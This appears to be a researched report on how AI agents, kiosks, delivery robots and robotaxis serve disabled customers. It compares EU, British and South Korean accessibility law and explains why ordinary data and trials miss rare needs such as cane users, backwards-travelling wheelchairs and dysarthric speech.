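### Where agents help disabled customers

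Many disabled people would rather deal with an agent than wait for a person. Deja Powell, a blind woman in Utah, says she held for five and a half hours before reaching a Social Security employee. An automated service that answers immediately at any hour would spare her that wait if it could handle her question. Auditors found that Social Security served 65% more callers in 2025 than in 2024, and they credit both its new phone system and staffing changes.

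Typed chat suits deaf customers and people whose speech is hard to understand, because they can use it without a relay operator and keep their business private. A blind customer can use it with her own screen reader if the chat window works properly. Blind people also use phone apps in which an AI model describes the camera's view, and these apps can read a label or screen aloud when nobody is there to ask.

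Human staff make mistakes too. Martha Willingham Hazen, who is blind, got three different answers from Social Security staff about how long it would take to correct her name. An advocate told Savin and colleagues that staff had wrongly told more than one client that only US citizens could apply for a disability benefit. An accurate AI agent could do better. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact, but there is no comparable figure for callers who dealt only with the bot.

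The bot that McGing and the advocates' clients dealt with gave set answers to set questions. Newer agents can hold a conversation and act on a request. GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that Social Security is adding generative and agentic AI. These agents may cope better with an unusual question or a badly spelt message, but they are more likely to make up a rule than a bot limited to 74 approved answers.

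A customer who relies on an agent because of her disability is often the least able to catch such a mistake. For example, a blind customer who uses the agent to read a screen may not notice that it has misread the price, as a sighted customer might. The Title III rule requires a human reader to read "effectively, accurately, and impartially", and a court could reasonably hold software that replaces the reader to the same test. The rule doesn't specify how many errors are too many. Errors also vary in severity, from a wrong opening time, which is a nuisance, to a wrong deadline for appealing against the loss of a benefit, which could cost someone her income.

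## How do European, British and Korean rules treat unstaffed services?

Under the ADA, a customer who can't use a silent kiosk usually has to complain or sue before anyone decides what the business owed her. The European Union, Britain and South Korea try to settle more of this in advance. EU law sets requirements that certain machines must meet before they go on sale. British law makes businesses plan for disabled customers, and a taxi company there needs a special permit to run without a driver. Of all these rules, only that permit requirement can stop a driverless taxi service from opening. South Korea requires accessible kiosks in most businesses that use them, and its law is the only one of the three that clearly covers an ordering screen in a restaurant.

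### Europe's rules for machines

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), works through national laws, which EU member states had to apply from 28 June 2025. According to Disability World, a website on disability policy, the Act binds manufacturers, importers and distributors as well as the businesses that serve customers. A manufacturer in the EU can't lawfully sell a new machine covered by the Act unless it meets the requirements, whereas Quest's American supplier was free to sell kiosk cases with no opening for headphones.

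A covered terminal must read its text aloud, work with the customer's own headset and have controls she can identify by touch. If it sets a time limit, it must alert her through more than one sense and let her extend the time. She must also be able to turn on an accessibility feature without having to use that feature first. A speech button that appears only on a silent touchscreen would not meet this requirement.

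The manufacturer has to assess the machine, keep technical records and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. National inspectors can order a machine off the market without waiting for a customer to sue. Customers and organisations acting for them can also go to court.

The Digital Accessibility Centre's *Self-service terminals* lists the machines covered by the European Accessibility Act as payment terminals, cash machines, ticket machines, check-in machines, queue-ticket machines in banks and information screens. Apart from payment terminals, the Act covers these machines only when they are part of a service it regulates, mainly consumer banking, passenger transport, telecommunications and online selling. A burger chain's ordering kiosk therefore probably needs an accessible card reader but not an accessible menu. A clinic's check-in screen is probably not covered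 at all, because health care isn't one of those services.

*Directive (EU) 2019/882* also excludes information terminals built into vehicles, so the passenger screen in a robotaxi doesn't have to comply. The booking app probably does, because it sells a service online. The directive does not require the car to have a ramp.

### Exemptions, the technical standard and old machines

Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. Larger ones can argue, much as a US business can, that a requirement would fundamentally alter the service or impose a disproportionate burden, but they have to write down their assessment, keep it for five years and tell the authorities that they are relying on it. A US business can raise the defence for the first time when a customer sues.

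The technical detail comes from EN 301 549, a European standard for accessible computer products and services. It includes tests for "closed functionality", its term for machines on which customers can't use their own screen readers. When the Act's duties began in June 2025, the available version of the standard had been written for an earlier directive on public-sector websites and apps, so passing its tests was good evidence of compliance but not automatic proof.

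Machines already in use get much more time. The directive's closing chapter, *Delegated acts, implementing powers and final provisions*, generally lets businesses keep using older products until 28 June 2030. But member states may let them keep self-service terminals until the end of their economic life, up to 20 years after first use. In a country that allows the full 20 years, a ticket machine installed in early June 2025 could stay until June 2045. Germany set its limit at 15 years. The European Union of the Deaf, which represents national deaf associations, gives 2045 as the last possible date for inaccessible terminals.

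This gives companies a reason to buy early. In a country that took the full option, a rail company that replaced all its ticket machines in spring 2025 could avoid the requirements for 20 years.

### AI agents in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to make their AI systems meet the requirements of the European Accessibility Act and the public-sector web directive, but only if the systems are classed as high-risk. High-risk uses include assessing whether someone qualifies for public benefits or a loan. This duty would therefore cover an agent that helps decide benefit claims, but not one that books hotel rooms or gives opening hours.

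This duty was scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so the duty does not apply directly to a robotaxi's driving software.

Until then, most customer-facing agents in Europe must follow only the ordinary accessibility rules, which already cover the websites and apps of banks and online shops. For banks, these rules go further than the American web standard by requiring that information about banking services be no harder than B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale of language ability. A bank's agent that gave dense, technical answers might break this rule.

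### Britain's duty to plan ahead

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. The duty resembles reasonable modification under the ADA, but a British business owes it to disabled people generally, so it has to consider their needs before any customer asks. A gym that removes its receptionists should work out beforehand how a blind member will get through the door, whereas under the ADA the member would usually have to request a change.

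No official approves the gym's plan before the gym opens, and enforcement still comes afterwards, through individual claims. Unlike under Title III of the ADA, a customer can win damages, including for injured feelings.

*FirstGroup v Paulley* (2017) shows how long a legal claim can take. In 2012 Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user, couldn't board a bus because a woman with a pushchair would not leave the wheelchair space. Almost five years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the bus company should have required its drivers to do more than ask passengers to move. Paulley received no damages. On a bus without staff, the company would need another way to persuade a passenger to move.

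The duty hasn't made staffed transport reliable either. The Department for Transport agreed that standards need to improve in its reply to the MPs' report *Access Denied*, and mentioned missed assistance, refusals to carry passengers and staff who don't know their responsibilities.

### The permit for driverless passenger services

Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government grant permits for passenger services in self-driving vehicles. A vehicle running under a permit is not legally a taxi, private hire vehicle or bus "for any purpose". The Equality Act makes taxi and private hire drivers personally responsible for carrying assistance dogs and helping wheelchair users, and those duties do not pass to a permit holder. The general duty to make adjustments is the obvious replacement, but in road transport it covers only listed kinds of vehicle, including taxis and private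 hire vehicles, so lawyers may dispute how it applies to a car that is legally neither.

Parliament added two provisions about disabled passengers. When deciding whether to grant a permit, the government must consider how far the permit would improve understanding of how to design and provide these services for older or disabled people. Every permit must also require its holder to publish reports, in particular on the steps it takes to meet these passengers' needs. A company that doesn't publish them commits an infringement and can face a financial penalty.

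The first provision requires the government only to "have regard" to the likely learning, so it can grant a permit to a company from which it expects to learn nothing. The test also gives more weight to knowledge than to service. A company with one ramp-equipped car in a fleet of 500 might teach the government a great deal about boarding while leaving most wheelchair users without a ride. According to the Department for Transport, the government's general equality duty also applies to permit decisions.

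*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) came into force on 15 May 2026. They cover procedure and contain no accessibility standard. A permit can last up to five years, although the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. The government can suspend or withdraw a permit if the company breaks a condition or an undertaking, or doesn't meet a material expectation stated in its application. For example, a company could lose its permit if it wrote that it would have 20 wheelchair-accessible cars by March and had none. A company could reduce this risk by promising very little in its application.

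The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which is guidance and not law, asks each applicant for an accessibility plan explaining how disabled people will book, contact the operator, travel with assistance dogs, and get in and out, including in an emergency. Companies should also record and investigate every problem a disabled person raises. Waymo's safety plan in California includes some of the same topics, but the British guidance covers accessible service as well as safety. It doesn't require any vehicle to take an occupied wheelchair.

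The same guidance warns that vehicles designed only for self-driving, without a driver's seat or manual controls, are unlikely to get approval under the current rules. Companies will therefore probably start by fitting self-driving equipment to existing cars. *The impact of automated transport on disabled people*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, reports that this would leave existing access problems in place. It also found that developers typically get the technology working safely before they turn to accessibility. A permit rule that requires an accessibility plan at the start could help get developers to consider accessibility earlier.

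Local authorities have the strongest power. A driverless taxi service needs consent from the body that licenses taxis where it operates, and the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) confirms that the Act sets no criteria for that decision. A council could refuse because none of the cars had a ramp. It must refuse in writing, with reasons, within six weeks, or the law treats it as having consented. It can't attach conditions to its consent, so it has to negotiate for ramps before the formal request arrives.

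The government has not yet settled what the public reports must contain. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) describes 125 replies to a question about this. Respondents suggested waiting times, the share of journeys by disabled passengers, complaints, and the number of trips that used a ramp or lift. One local authority wanted companies to publish how often automated ramps deployed successfully. The government passed the ideas to a new accessibility advisory panel and promised further guidance. Reports that only describe helpful features, as Waymo's help pages do, would not show how well those features work.

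### London's trials

London's first robotaxi service doesn't use this system. Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 under ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the driver's seat. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by then.

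The trial has 15 cars, and more than 100,000 people have signed up (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). A disabled passenger still has a driver to help her find the car or stow her folded wheelchair, so the trial can't show much about how she would manage alone. The companies also have no permit, so they don't have to publish the accessibility reports that the Act requires of permit holders.

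Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disability rights organisation, told Giles that driverless taxis would end refusals of guide dogs, which she called "an exciting prospect". She also said many disabled people rely on drivers to find the taxi, carry luggage or use a ramp. She said train companies had already cut staff and "we don't want assistance to disappear from taxis in the same way".

Fully driverless rides may take a while to reach London. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) blames infighting at Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the capital's taxis, as well as technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. In August the London Assembly's transport committee, which scrutinises TfL but can't direct it, said it would not expect TfL to consent to such services yet because of unanswered questions about passenger safety (London Assembly).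 The committee's October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026), includes accessibility among its criteria for consent. If TfL adopted those criteria, it could insist on accessible vehicles before any service began.

### South Korea's kiosk law

South Korea amended its disability discrimination law to cover kiosks and mobile apps. The kiosk duty applied first to public institutions, in January 2024, and then to private businesses in stages according to size (Smart City Korea, 2024).

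| Date | Who had to comply |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Public institutions, for new kiosks |
| July 2024 | Businesses with 100 or more employees, for new kiosks |
| January 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 100 employees and at least 15 pyeong (about 50 square metres) of floor space, for new kiosks |
| 28 January 2026 | Businesses and institutions with kiosks installed before the duty began |

Korea gave owners of existing kiosks two years to comply, whereas EU countries may allow up to 20. Korea requires features such as voice guidance, Braille or raised buttons, and screens whose height or display adjusts for wheelchair users and people with low vision, according to KMA's *New Accessibility Mandate for Automated Kiosks* (2026). Its rules cover kiosks in most kinds of business, including a restaurant's ordering screen, but the EU's rules would probably cover only the screen's card reader.

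Small businesses objected to the cost. The Asia Business Daily's *Revising the Disability Discrimination Act to Alleviate Burdens on Small Self-Employed Businesses* reported that even people who ran shops alone would have to replace both their floors and their kiosks, and that the government was reviewing the whole decree. Qualifying smaller businesses can now comply in other ways, such as providing an assistive device or help from staff.

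The staff option makes sense in a small café, where the owner is a few steps from the kiosk. It doesn't work in a small shop with no staff, which would have to provide a device that a blind customer could find and use alone.

Korean law also relies on complaints more than its deadlines suggest. The fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000 (The Asia Business Daily's *A 30 Million Won Fine for Stores Without Installation*), is for defying an order from the justice minister, not for missing a deadline. Such an order normally follows a complaint to the National Human Rights Commission and a recommendation that the business ignored.

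### Which rules reach a service before it opens?

The table applies the laws described above to three new services.

| New service | European Union | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Accessible booking app, probably; no ramp | Accessibility plan and local consent; no ramp unless the local authority insists | Accessible booking app |
| Check-in kiosk at an unstaffed clinic | Probably nothing specific | Duty to plan for blind patients; no technical standard | Accessible kiosk, or an alternative if the clinic is small enough |
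| Online shop's chat agent | Accessible website and app, unless the shop is tiny | Duty to plan; no technical standard | Accessible app |

Korea's rules do the most to make kiosks accessible before customers use them, because they specify which features the owner must buy and by when. The EU's rules on manufacturers are harder to break for the machines they cover, because a small shop can't buy a new non-compliant card terminal by mistake. Neither approach provides help for a customer who becomes confused or needs someone to lift something.

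The British permit is the best design described here for driverless taxis, because an official must review the whole service before it starts and can ask who will help a passenger out of a stranded car. However, the official has no minimum standard to apply. The ADA's purchasing rule for vans sets a firm requirement, but companies can avoid it by buying cars. None of the laws has a technical test for whether a chat agent understands a disabled customer.

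There is little evidence of what any of these rules have achieved. The European Commission's first report on the Accessibility Act isn't due until 2030, and Britain's permit scheme is so new that there are no permit reports to examine. In Korea, the kiosk maker LG (2023) announced a model with a tactile keypad, spoken menus and a low-position mode, and planned to install it in franchise shops from the second half of that year. LG presents this as a voluntary step ahead of the law, though it probably also expected the legal deadlines to create customers. The announcement can't show how many shops bought the kiosk.

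A Korean government survey from 2024 found that seven in ten people with visual impairments and six in ten wheelchair users would rather order from staff than use a kiosk (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Most disabled users still find self-service kiosks difficult to use, says survey*, 2025). Most private businesses did not yet have to comply, so the results are better evidence of the problem than of the law's effect. The survey also didn't measure how many kiosks met the standard. If the ministry repeated it now that the last deadline has passed, and also checked a sample of kiosks, it could distinguish shops that ignored the law from shops whose customers disliked even compliant kiosks.

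## Why do ordinary data and tests miss rare assistance needs?

A company usually judges an automated service by its records of past trips or calls and by a trial on a sample of new ones. Both can show excellent results while the service regularly fails people with a particular assistance need. The need may be so rare that the trial includes hardly any cases of it. People the service shuts out never appear in its records, and the records seldom identify the disabled customers who do appear, partly for privacy reasons. Collecting more data of the same kind solves only the problem of rarity.

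### How a large trial can miss a serious fault

Suppose that one robotaxi trip in 2,000 involves a passenger who needs extra time to reach the car, and that the car drives off without her 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) A trial of 10,000 trips would include about five such passengers. The chance that the car waits for all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the trial will probably miss the fault. Across all trips, the failure rate is one in 20,000, or 0.005%.

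| Trips in the trial | Passengers who need extra time | Chance that the trial shows no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 59% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 35% |
| 60,000 | 30 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Even a trial that catches the fault can mislead the engineers. They see one abandoned passenger in 10,000 trips, which looks like bad luck. Knowing that only five of those passengers needed extra time would make the failure more worrying, but one failure in five is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 70%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 failure-free pickups of passengers who need extra time, which would take about 600,000 trips.

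Targets for the overall failure rate also give engineers little reason to fix the fault. If the car fails other passengers once in 1,000 trips, the total failure rate is 0.105%. Ending every failure for the passengers who need extra time would lower it to 0.100%. The team could get the same improvement by cutting failures for other passengers by a twentieth, which is probably easier.

Needs that each arise only once in 2,000 trips matter because there are many of them. If 100 such needs each arose that often, and never on the same trip, they would affect one trip in 20. If the car failed to meet each one 10% of the time, the 10,000-trip trial would show no failures for about 59 of the 100.

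### Customers who never enter the records

A bigger sample helps only if it includes the people who need the assistance. Waymo's driverless cars can't take someone seated in a power wheelchair, so a hundred million trips would contain no more evidence about how to serve that passenger than a single trip would.

When a service excludes only some people, its records can be misleading. Suppose 100 people with unclear speech each call a bank's voice agent, and it can't understand 40 of them. Those 40 go to a branch from then on. The other 60, whose speech is easier to follow, keep calling, and the agent fails on 2% of their calls. The next year's log shows a 2% failure rate, even though the agent couldn't understand 40% of the original callers. Social Security's phone survey has a similar gap because callers who reach only the automated service can't take it.

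Engineers may also delete the few unusual cases that do get into the data. In *We Count*, a talk at a workshop on the web and machine learning, Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes people who leave no digital traces because they are shut out of digital services. Treviranus also describes data that developers mistake for noise and remove to improve performance. The recorded path of a wheelchair that stops, turns and reverses could easily look like a position error.

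Research on disabled people also leaves some of them out, often for practical reasons. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) surveyed people who use mobility aids, asking them to judge photographs of pavements. It left white canes out of its main groups because most people who use them are blind or have low vision. It also left out artificial limbs, which are so individual that they reveal little about mobility-aid users as a group, though respondents could still name another aid. Both choices are reasonable for a survey, but anyone who later trains software on the answers will have almost no data about blind pedestrians or people with prosthetic legs.

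### Records that don't mention disability

A typical trip log has times, places and outcomes but no field for disability, and many customers wouldn't want one. Treviranus said in *The Human Starburst* (2026), an interview for the podcast This is HCD, that stigma and discrimination deter people from identifying themselves as disabled. In her earlier talk, she said that removing names doesn't protect someone with highly unusual needs. If only one person in a district travels with a ventilator and goes to the same clinic three times a week, a log without names still identifies her.

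A company can't calculate a failure rate for these customers even when it has many of them. If one trip in 2,000 involves a passenger who needs extra time, a fleet as busy as Waymo's in California, with about 1.35 million trips a month, would meet about 675 such passengers a month and leave about 68 of them behind. In the log, those 68 would look the same as passengers who changed their minds or couldn't find the car.

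Public driving data has the same gap. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that widely used datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset sort road users into broad classes like pedestrians, cars and cyclists. These datasets don't separate pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't, so a detector tested on them gets one score for all pedestrians.

### Detecting people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs

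Liu and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal built their own dataset to measure this. They filmed volunteers in a car park from a camera on a four-metre pole and labelled about 28,000 images. They then trained seven standard detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. The score in the table, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds each person, assigns the right category and draws a tight box around them.

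| Person in the image | Lowest score of the seven detectors | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with no aid | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Pedestrian with a cane | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Person walking with a walker | 8.4% | 52.2% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 12.7% | 44.2% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 34.9% | 72.2% |

Wheelchair users were easier to detect than ordinary pedestrians, so the common worry that software can't see a wheelchair is too simple. Detectors did worst on cane users, mainly because they mistook them for pedestrians without an aid, as a cane is thin and covers few pixels. That mistake may not matter when a car only has to stop for a person in front of it, but it matters more if the software then predicts that the person will cross at an ordinary walking pace or step back quickly from the kerb. Detection was much worse for all groups when people were partly hidden,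 and no detector scored above 14% in those cases.

The detectors are research models that work from a single camera image, while cars such as Waymo's also use lasers and radar, so these figures don't measure how well any robotaxi performs. The wheelchair scores may also overstate the detectors' accuracy, since the collection contains only three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The volunteers were graduate students acting out scenes, and none used a mobility aid in daily life, so they may not have moved like people who do.

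*DROW* (2016) describes a laser-based detector for robots. The detector found wheelchairs well but did worse on walkers, which it often confused with wheelchairs. The paper suggests that one cause might be training data with too many wheelchairs and too few walkers. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reports that the main earlier collection of mobility-aid images, with more than 17,000, comes from indoor settings such as hospitals.

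A car that carries wheelchair users has to distinguish powered chairs from manual ones, because powered chairs are heavier and need more floor space. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained four models to do this on 4,362 images and tested them on 194 photographs from other photographers and web pages. The best model recognised 95% of the manual wheelchairs but 84% of the powered ones. Its overall accuracy was 92% because three-quarters of the test photographs showed manual wheelchairs. The other three models also did worse on powered chairs.

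Strong blur, which might come from rain or a dirty lens, cut the best model's combined score for the two classes from 0.89 to 0.60. When Ahmed and colleagues set the model to give no answer on the 30% of pictures where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. At a kerb, this would help only if someone could handle the other 30%.

### Unclear speech

Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. If a caller says "I need a cab to the clinic" and the software transcribes it as "I need a cap to clinic", it has made two errors in seven words, a rate of 29%. Both errors count equally, although losing "cab" does more harm than losing "the".

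Dysarthria is slurred, slow or weak speech caused by poor muscle control, for example after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) compared several models on 11,218 recordings rated for severity. Every model's accuracy fell most steeply between ratings 2 and 3. An average across all callers would hide a drop like that. If 90 of 100 callers had mild dysarthria and a 10% error rate, and the other ten had a 50% error rate, the average would be a tolerable 14%.

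In the same study, a model received extra context along with the audio. After further training, it recovered 17% of the words that an audio-only version had missed through consonant errors and 20% of those missed through vowel errors. The gain disappeared on another measure because one of the models, Voxtral-Small, made about as many new errors as it fixed.

Training a speech recogniser on one speaker with dysarthria does not necessarily help it understand another. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), researchers tuned recognisers to individual speakers and then tested each across the group. The average word error rate was 52% to 54%, or roughly one error for every two words. Two models, each tuned to a speaker with more severe dysarthria, did better across the group than one tuned to a speaker with a milder case. The sample was too small to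 show why.

Testing speech recognisers on stuttered speech also requires deciding what counts as a correct transcript. If a caller says "I w-want, I want a refund", a transcript could record every repetition or only the sentence he meant. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) scored 11 recognisers against both kinds of transcript. It warns that developers may call a system the best for stuttered speech without telling buyers that they optimised it to remove the stutter. A booking agent needs the sentence the caller meant, whereas a speech therapist might need every repetition. A company that buys a recogniser on its published score has to check which kind of transcript the testers used.

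Deaf people's speech differs again, so a good score on dysarthric or stuttered speech isn't evidence that a recogniser can follow a deaf caller.

### Models that judge whether someone can get through

A robotaxi that picks a drop-off point, or an app that plans a walk to it, has to judge whether a particular passenger can use the pavement. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could in principle make that judgment, and several groups tested them in 2026.

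*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 scenes in which the start, goal and obstacles stay the same but the user's mobility changes. The right route depends on the user, since a step that one person can walk over blocks another. The models often failed to adapt their route, or their judgment of what was safe, to the user.

Models also rely on the features that are easiest to see. *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?* (Wang, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's accessibility ratings at 407 places on the University of Florida campus with location data showing where wheelchairs had lingered, a rough sign of difficulty. The model gave higher ratings to places with kerb ramps and crossings. Its ratings matched the wheelchair data less well where the problem was a subtle fault in the surface or a temporary obstruction. Street photographs can be years old, so they may not show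 a bin or parked scooter that was there later.

In another test, WalkGPT, a model designed for pedestrian navigation, showed the same weakness. It described 50 pictures of pavement barriers and mentioned kerbs, vehicles and vegetation in every description, but never a kerb ramp or a damaged surface.

These studies are about routes. They don't test whether an agent that takes bookings recognises a disabled customer's request to change a rule, so they don't show how often an agent would make the hotel's mistake about the guide dog.

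### A wheelchair that travels backwards

Treviranus's best-known evidence on this subject is an anecdote about machine-learning models that a Canadian transport ministry asked her to try out. The models determined whether an automated vehicle should proceed, stop or turn at a junction. She tested them with recordings of a friend who pushes her own wheelchair backwards. Every model would have had the vehicle proceed and run the friend over.

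The developers told her not to worry, because they would add data about people in wheelchairs at junctions. When she tested the models again with that data, they made the same decision with greater confidence, because they had learned from it that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

A simple calculation shows how more data can have this effect. Suppose a model starts by treating forwards and backwards wheelchair travel as equally likely, then updates by counting recordings. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n recordings of wheelchairs that all went forwards, it gives a backwards wheelchair a probability of 1/(n + 2). That is 8% after 10 recordings and 0.1% after 1,000. The added recordings improve its predictions for most wheelchair users but worsen them for the person who travels backwards. Showing it the same 1,000 recordings twice, which engineers call oversampling, would lower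 the probability of backwards travel further.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Treviranus dates the test to 2013 in the podcast and to 2015 in the earlier talk, and she doesn't name the models or give their scores in either. DREDF calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. Its retelling adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person, which isn't in Treviranus's versions. She has complained that people retell the story inaccurately.

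The models were also more than a decade old. A current robotaxi measures the speed and direction of nearby people and objects, so it would have more information than just which way a wheelchair faces. Treviranus said in 2026 that developers still hadn't solved the problem, but she didn't describe a newer test. The story shows how adding data can fail, but we can't infer from it how often that happens today.

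People make this mistake too. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes another friend, or perhaps the same one. Adam has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk. At junctions, strangers sometimes grab the wheelchair, turn it round and push him back to the pavement he came from. He can explain himself to them, though with difficulty because his speech is also affected, but he can't explain himself to a passing car.

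### Collisions and blocked pavements

In the best-documented recent collision, on 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California. As he sped up to get round it, the robot braked and he hit it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

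Serve said that a system meant to predict where pedestrians are going and give way to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then stopped abruptly because it sensed someone close by, which its designers consider the safe response. Stopping is usually safe around someone on foot, who can step aside, but a scooter that is already accelerating needs room to turn.

The collision became public because Chaney filmed it, and the video had more than 26 million views within two weeks. A log that counted every emergency stop as a success would have counted this one too. Some viewers accused Chaney of staging the collision, and he received death threats, which may discourage others from reporting collisions. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The company promised to improve the robots' navigation.

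Robots can also obstruct people without touching them. On 31 August 2026 a group of Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error made several reroute at once. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a woman out running filmed them, with the caption "Run route was crowded this morning." No wheelchair user was reported there. For a runner this was an amusing delay, but someone in a wheelchair might have had to turn back to the last kerb ramp and travel in the road.

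Two videos can't show how common such incidents are. For driverless cars, advocates are asking for assurance before there is a record of harm. In its statement on Waymo, Disability Rights Oregon told Portland's City Council that the cars must reliably recognise wheelchair users at crossings.

### Why adding "a wheelchair user" isn't enough

A company could add thousands of pictures labelled "wheelchair user" to its training data, but that label covers people with very different needs. Ahmed and colleagues sort wheelchairs into seven types, five manual and two powered. Sports wheelchairs with slanted wheels are easier to push and turn than standard ones, but they tip over more easily on a ramp. A powered chair with a reclining seat needs more clearance, and its centre of gravity shifts as the seat moves.

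The labels can be unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues dropped 75 Montréal images they had planned to use because their annotators had judged the wheelchairs to be powered, while the collection described its wheelchair class as self-propelled.

Dividing wheelchair users into types makes the exposure problem worse. If wheelchair users took one trip in 2,000, a 10,000-trip trial would include about five of their trips, too few to cover seven types. Even if all seven were equally common, the company would need 70,000 trips to meet about five of each, and that estimate leaves out differences in how each person moves, speaks or transfers to a seat.

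People with the same kind of aid also disagree about what they can manage. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed the pavement survey that had left out white canes. In the data used, 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs looked at the same 50 pictures and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of people with the same aid agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of picture and aid. For damaged surfaces, narrow pavements and objects in the way, between 30% and 60% of people went against their group's tendency.

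Maia and colleagues then tried to predict each person's answers about pictures that were new to their model. They measured the error in its probability forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving "yes", "no" and "unsure" equal chances would score 0.67. The model scored 0.550 with only the type of aid a person used, and 0.479 with eight of that person's answers about other pictures.

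The study also tested a forecast that no real service could make, based on how other users of the same aid had answered about the same picture. It scored 0.514, which was worse than the forecast based on eight of the person's own answers. Putting those eight answers into a vision-language model's prompt didn't work. That approach scored 0.562, slightly worse than the forecast based only on the person's aid.

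Treviranus makes the general point more strongly, saying that "the only common data characteristic in disability is distance from the average". That overstates it a little, since wheelchair users as a group need ramps and deaf customers need text. A company can plan for those needs from the category alone, but it can't tell from the category whether a particular passenger can cross six metres of broken pavement to reach the car.

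## How can these systems be trained and tested for needs that rarely appear?

Companies can train their systems for rare needs by paying disabled people for recordings, simulating scenes, adapting the software to individual customers or writing down when an agent should change a rule. The evidence is strongest for paid recordings, at least for speech. Companies can't tell from any of these methods whether the service is good enough for a particular group, so they also have to test it with that group. To be 95% sure that the service fails people with a particular need less than 1% of the time, a company needs 299 trials without a failure.

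### Paying people for recordings

By the end of September 2025, the Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, had recordings from about 2,000 people. The speakers have Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles), or have had a stroke. Until 2023, the largest public English collection of such speech suitable for repeatable tests had 16 speakers.

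According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*, participants read sentences aloud and answer questions such as "What are your hobbies?" They get $180 in gift codes for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can get up to $90. Disability organisations and focus groups helped to write the prompts. If all 2,000 people finished and each had a helper who got the full $90, the gift codes would total $540,000. Staff and transcription cost extra, but $540,000 is a small sum for the sponsors, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

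In the project's first competition, teams adapted existing speech recognisers using about 290 hours of these recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers kept the test audio on a private server and used only speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The best unadapted recogniser got 17.8% of the words wrong, and the winning entry got 8.1% wrong.

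People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of that speech, because the project recruited only them at first. The final test had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to score each group separately.

Counting wrong words can also favor the less useful transcript. When a speaker said "how do you spell exercise", one system heard "how do you feel exercise" and another "how to spell exercise". The first has fewer word errors, but only the second would get the speaker a useful answer, so Zheng and colleagues also scored how well each transcript kept the meaning.

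In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a recogniser for the second competition on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. They grouped 124 new speakers by how badly another recogniser, Whisper, had transcribed their speech. The table shows the share of characters each version got wrong in sentences that were not in its training data.

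| How well Whisper understood the speaker | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (under 5% of characters wrong) | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Fairly well (5–15%) | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Badly (15–30%) | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Worst (30% or more) | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

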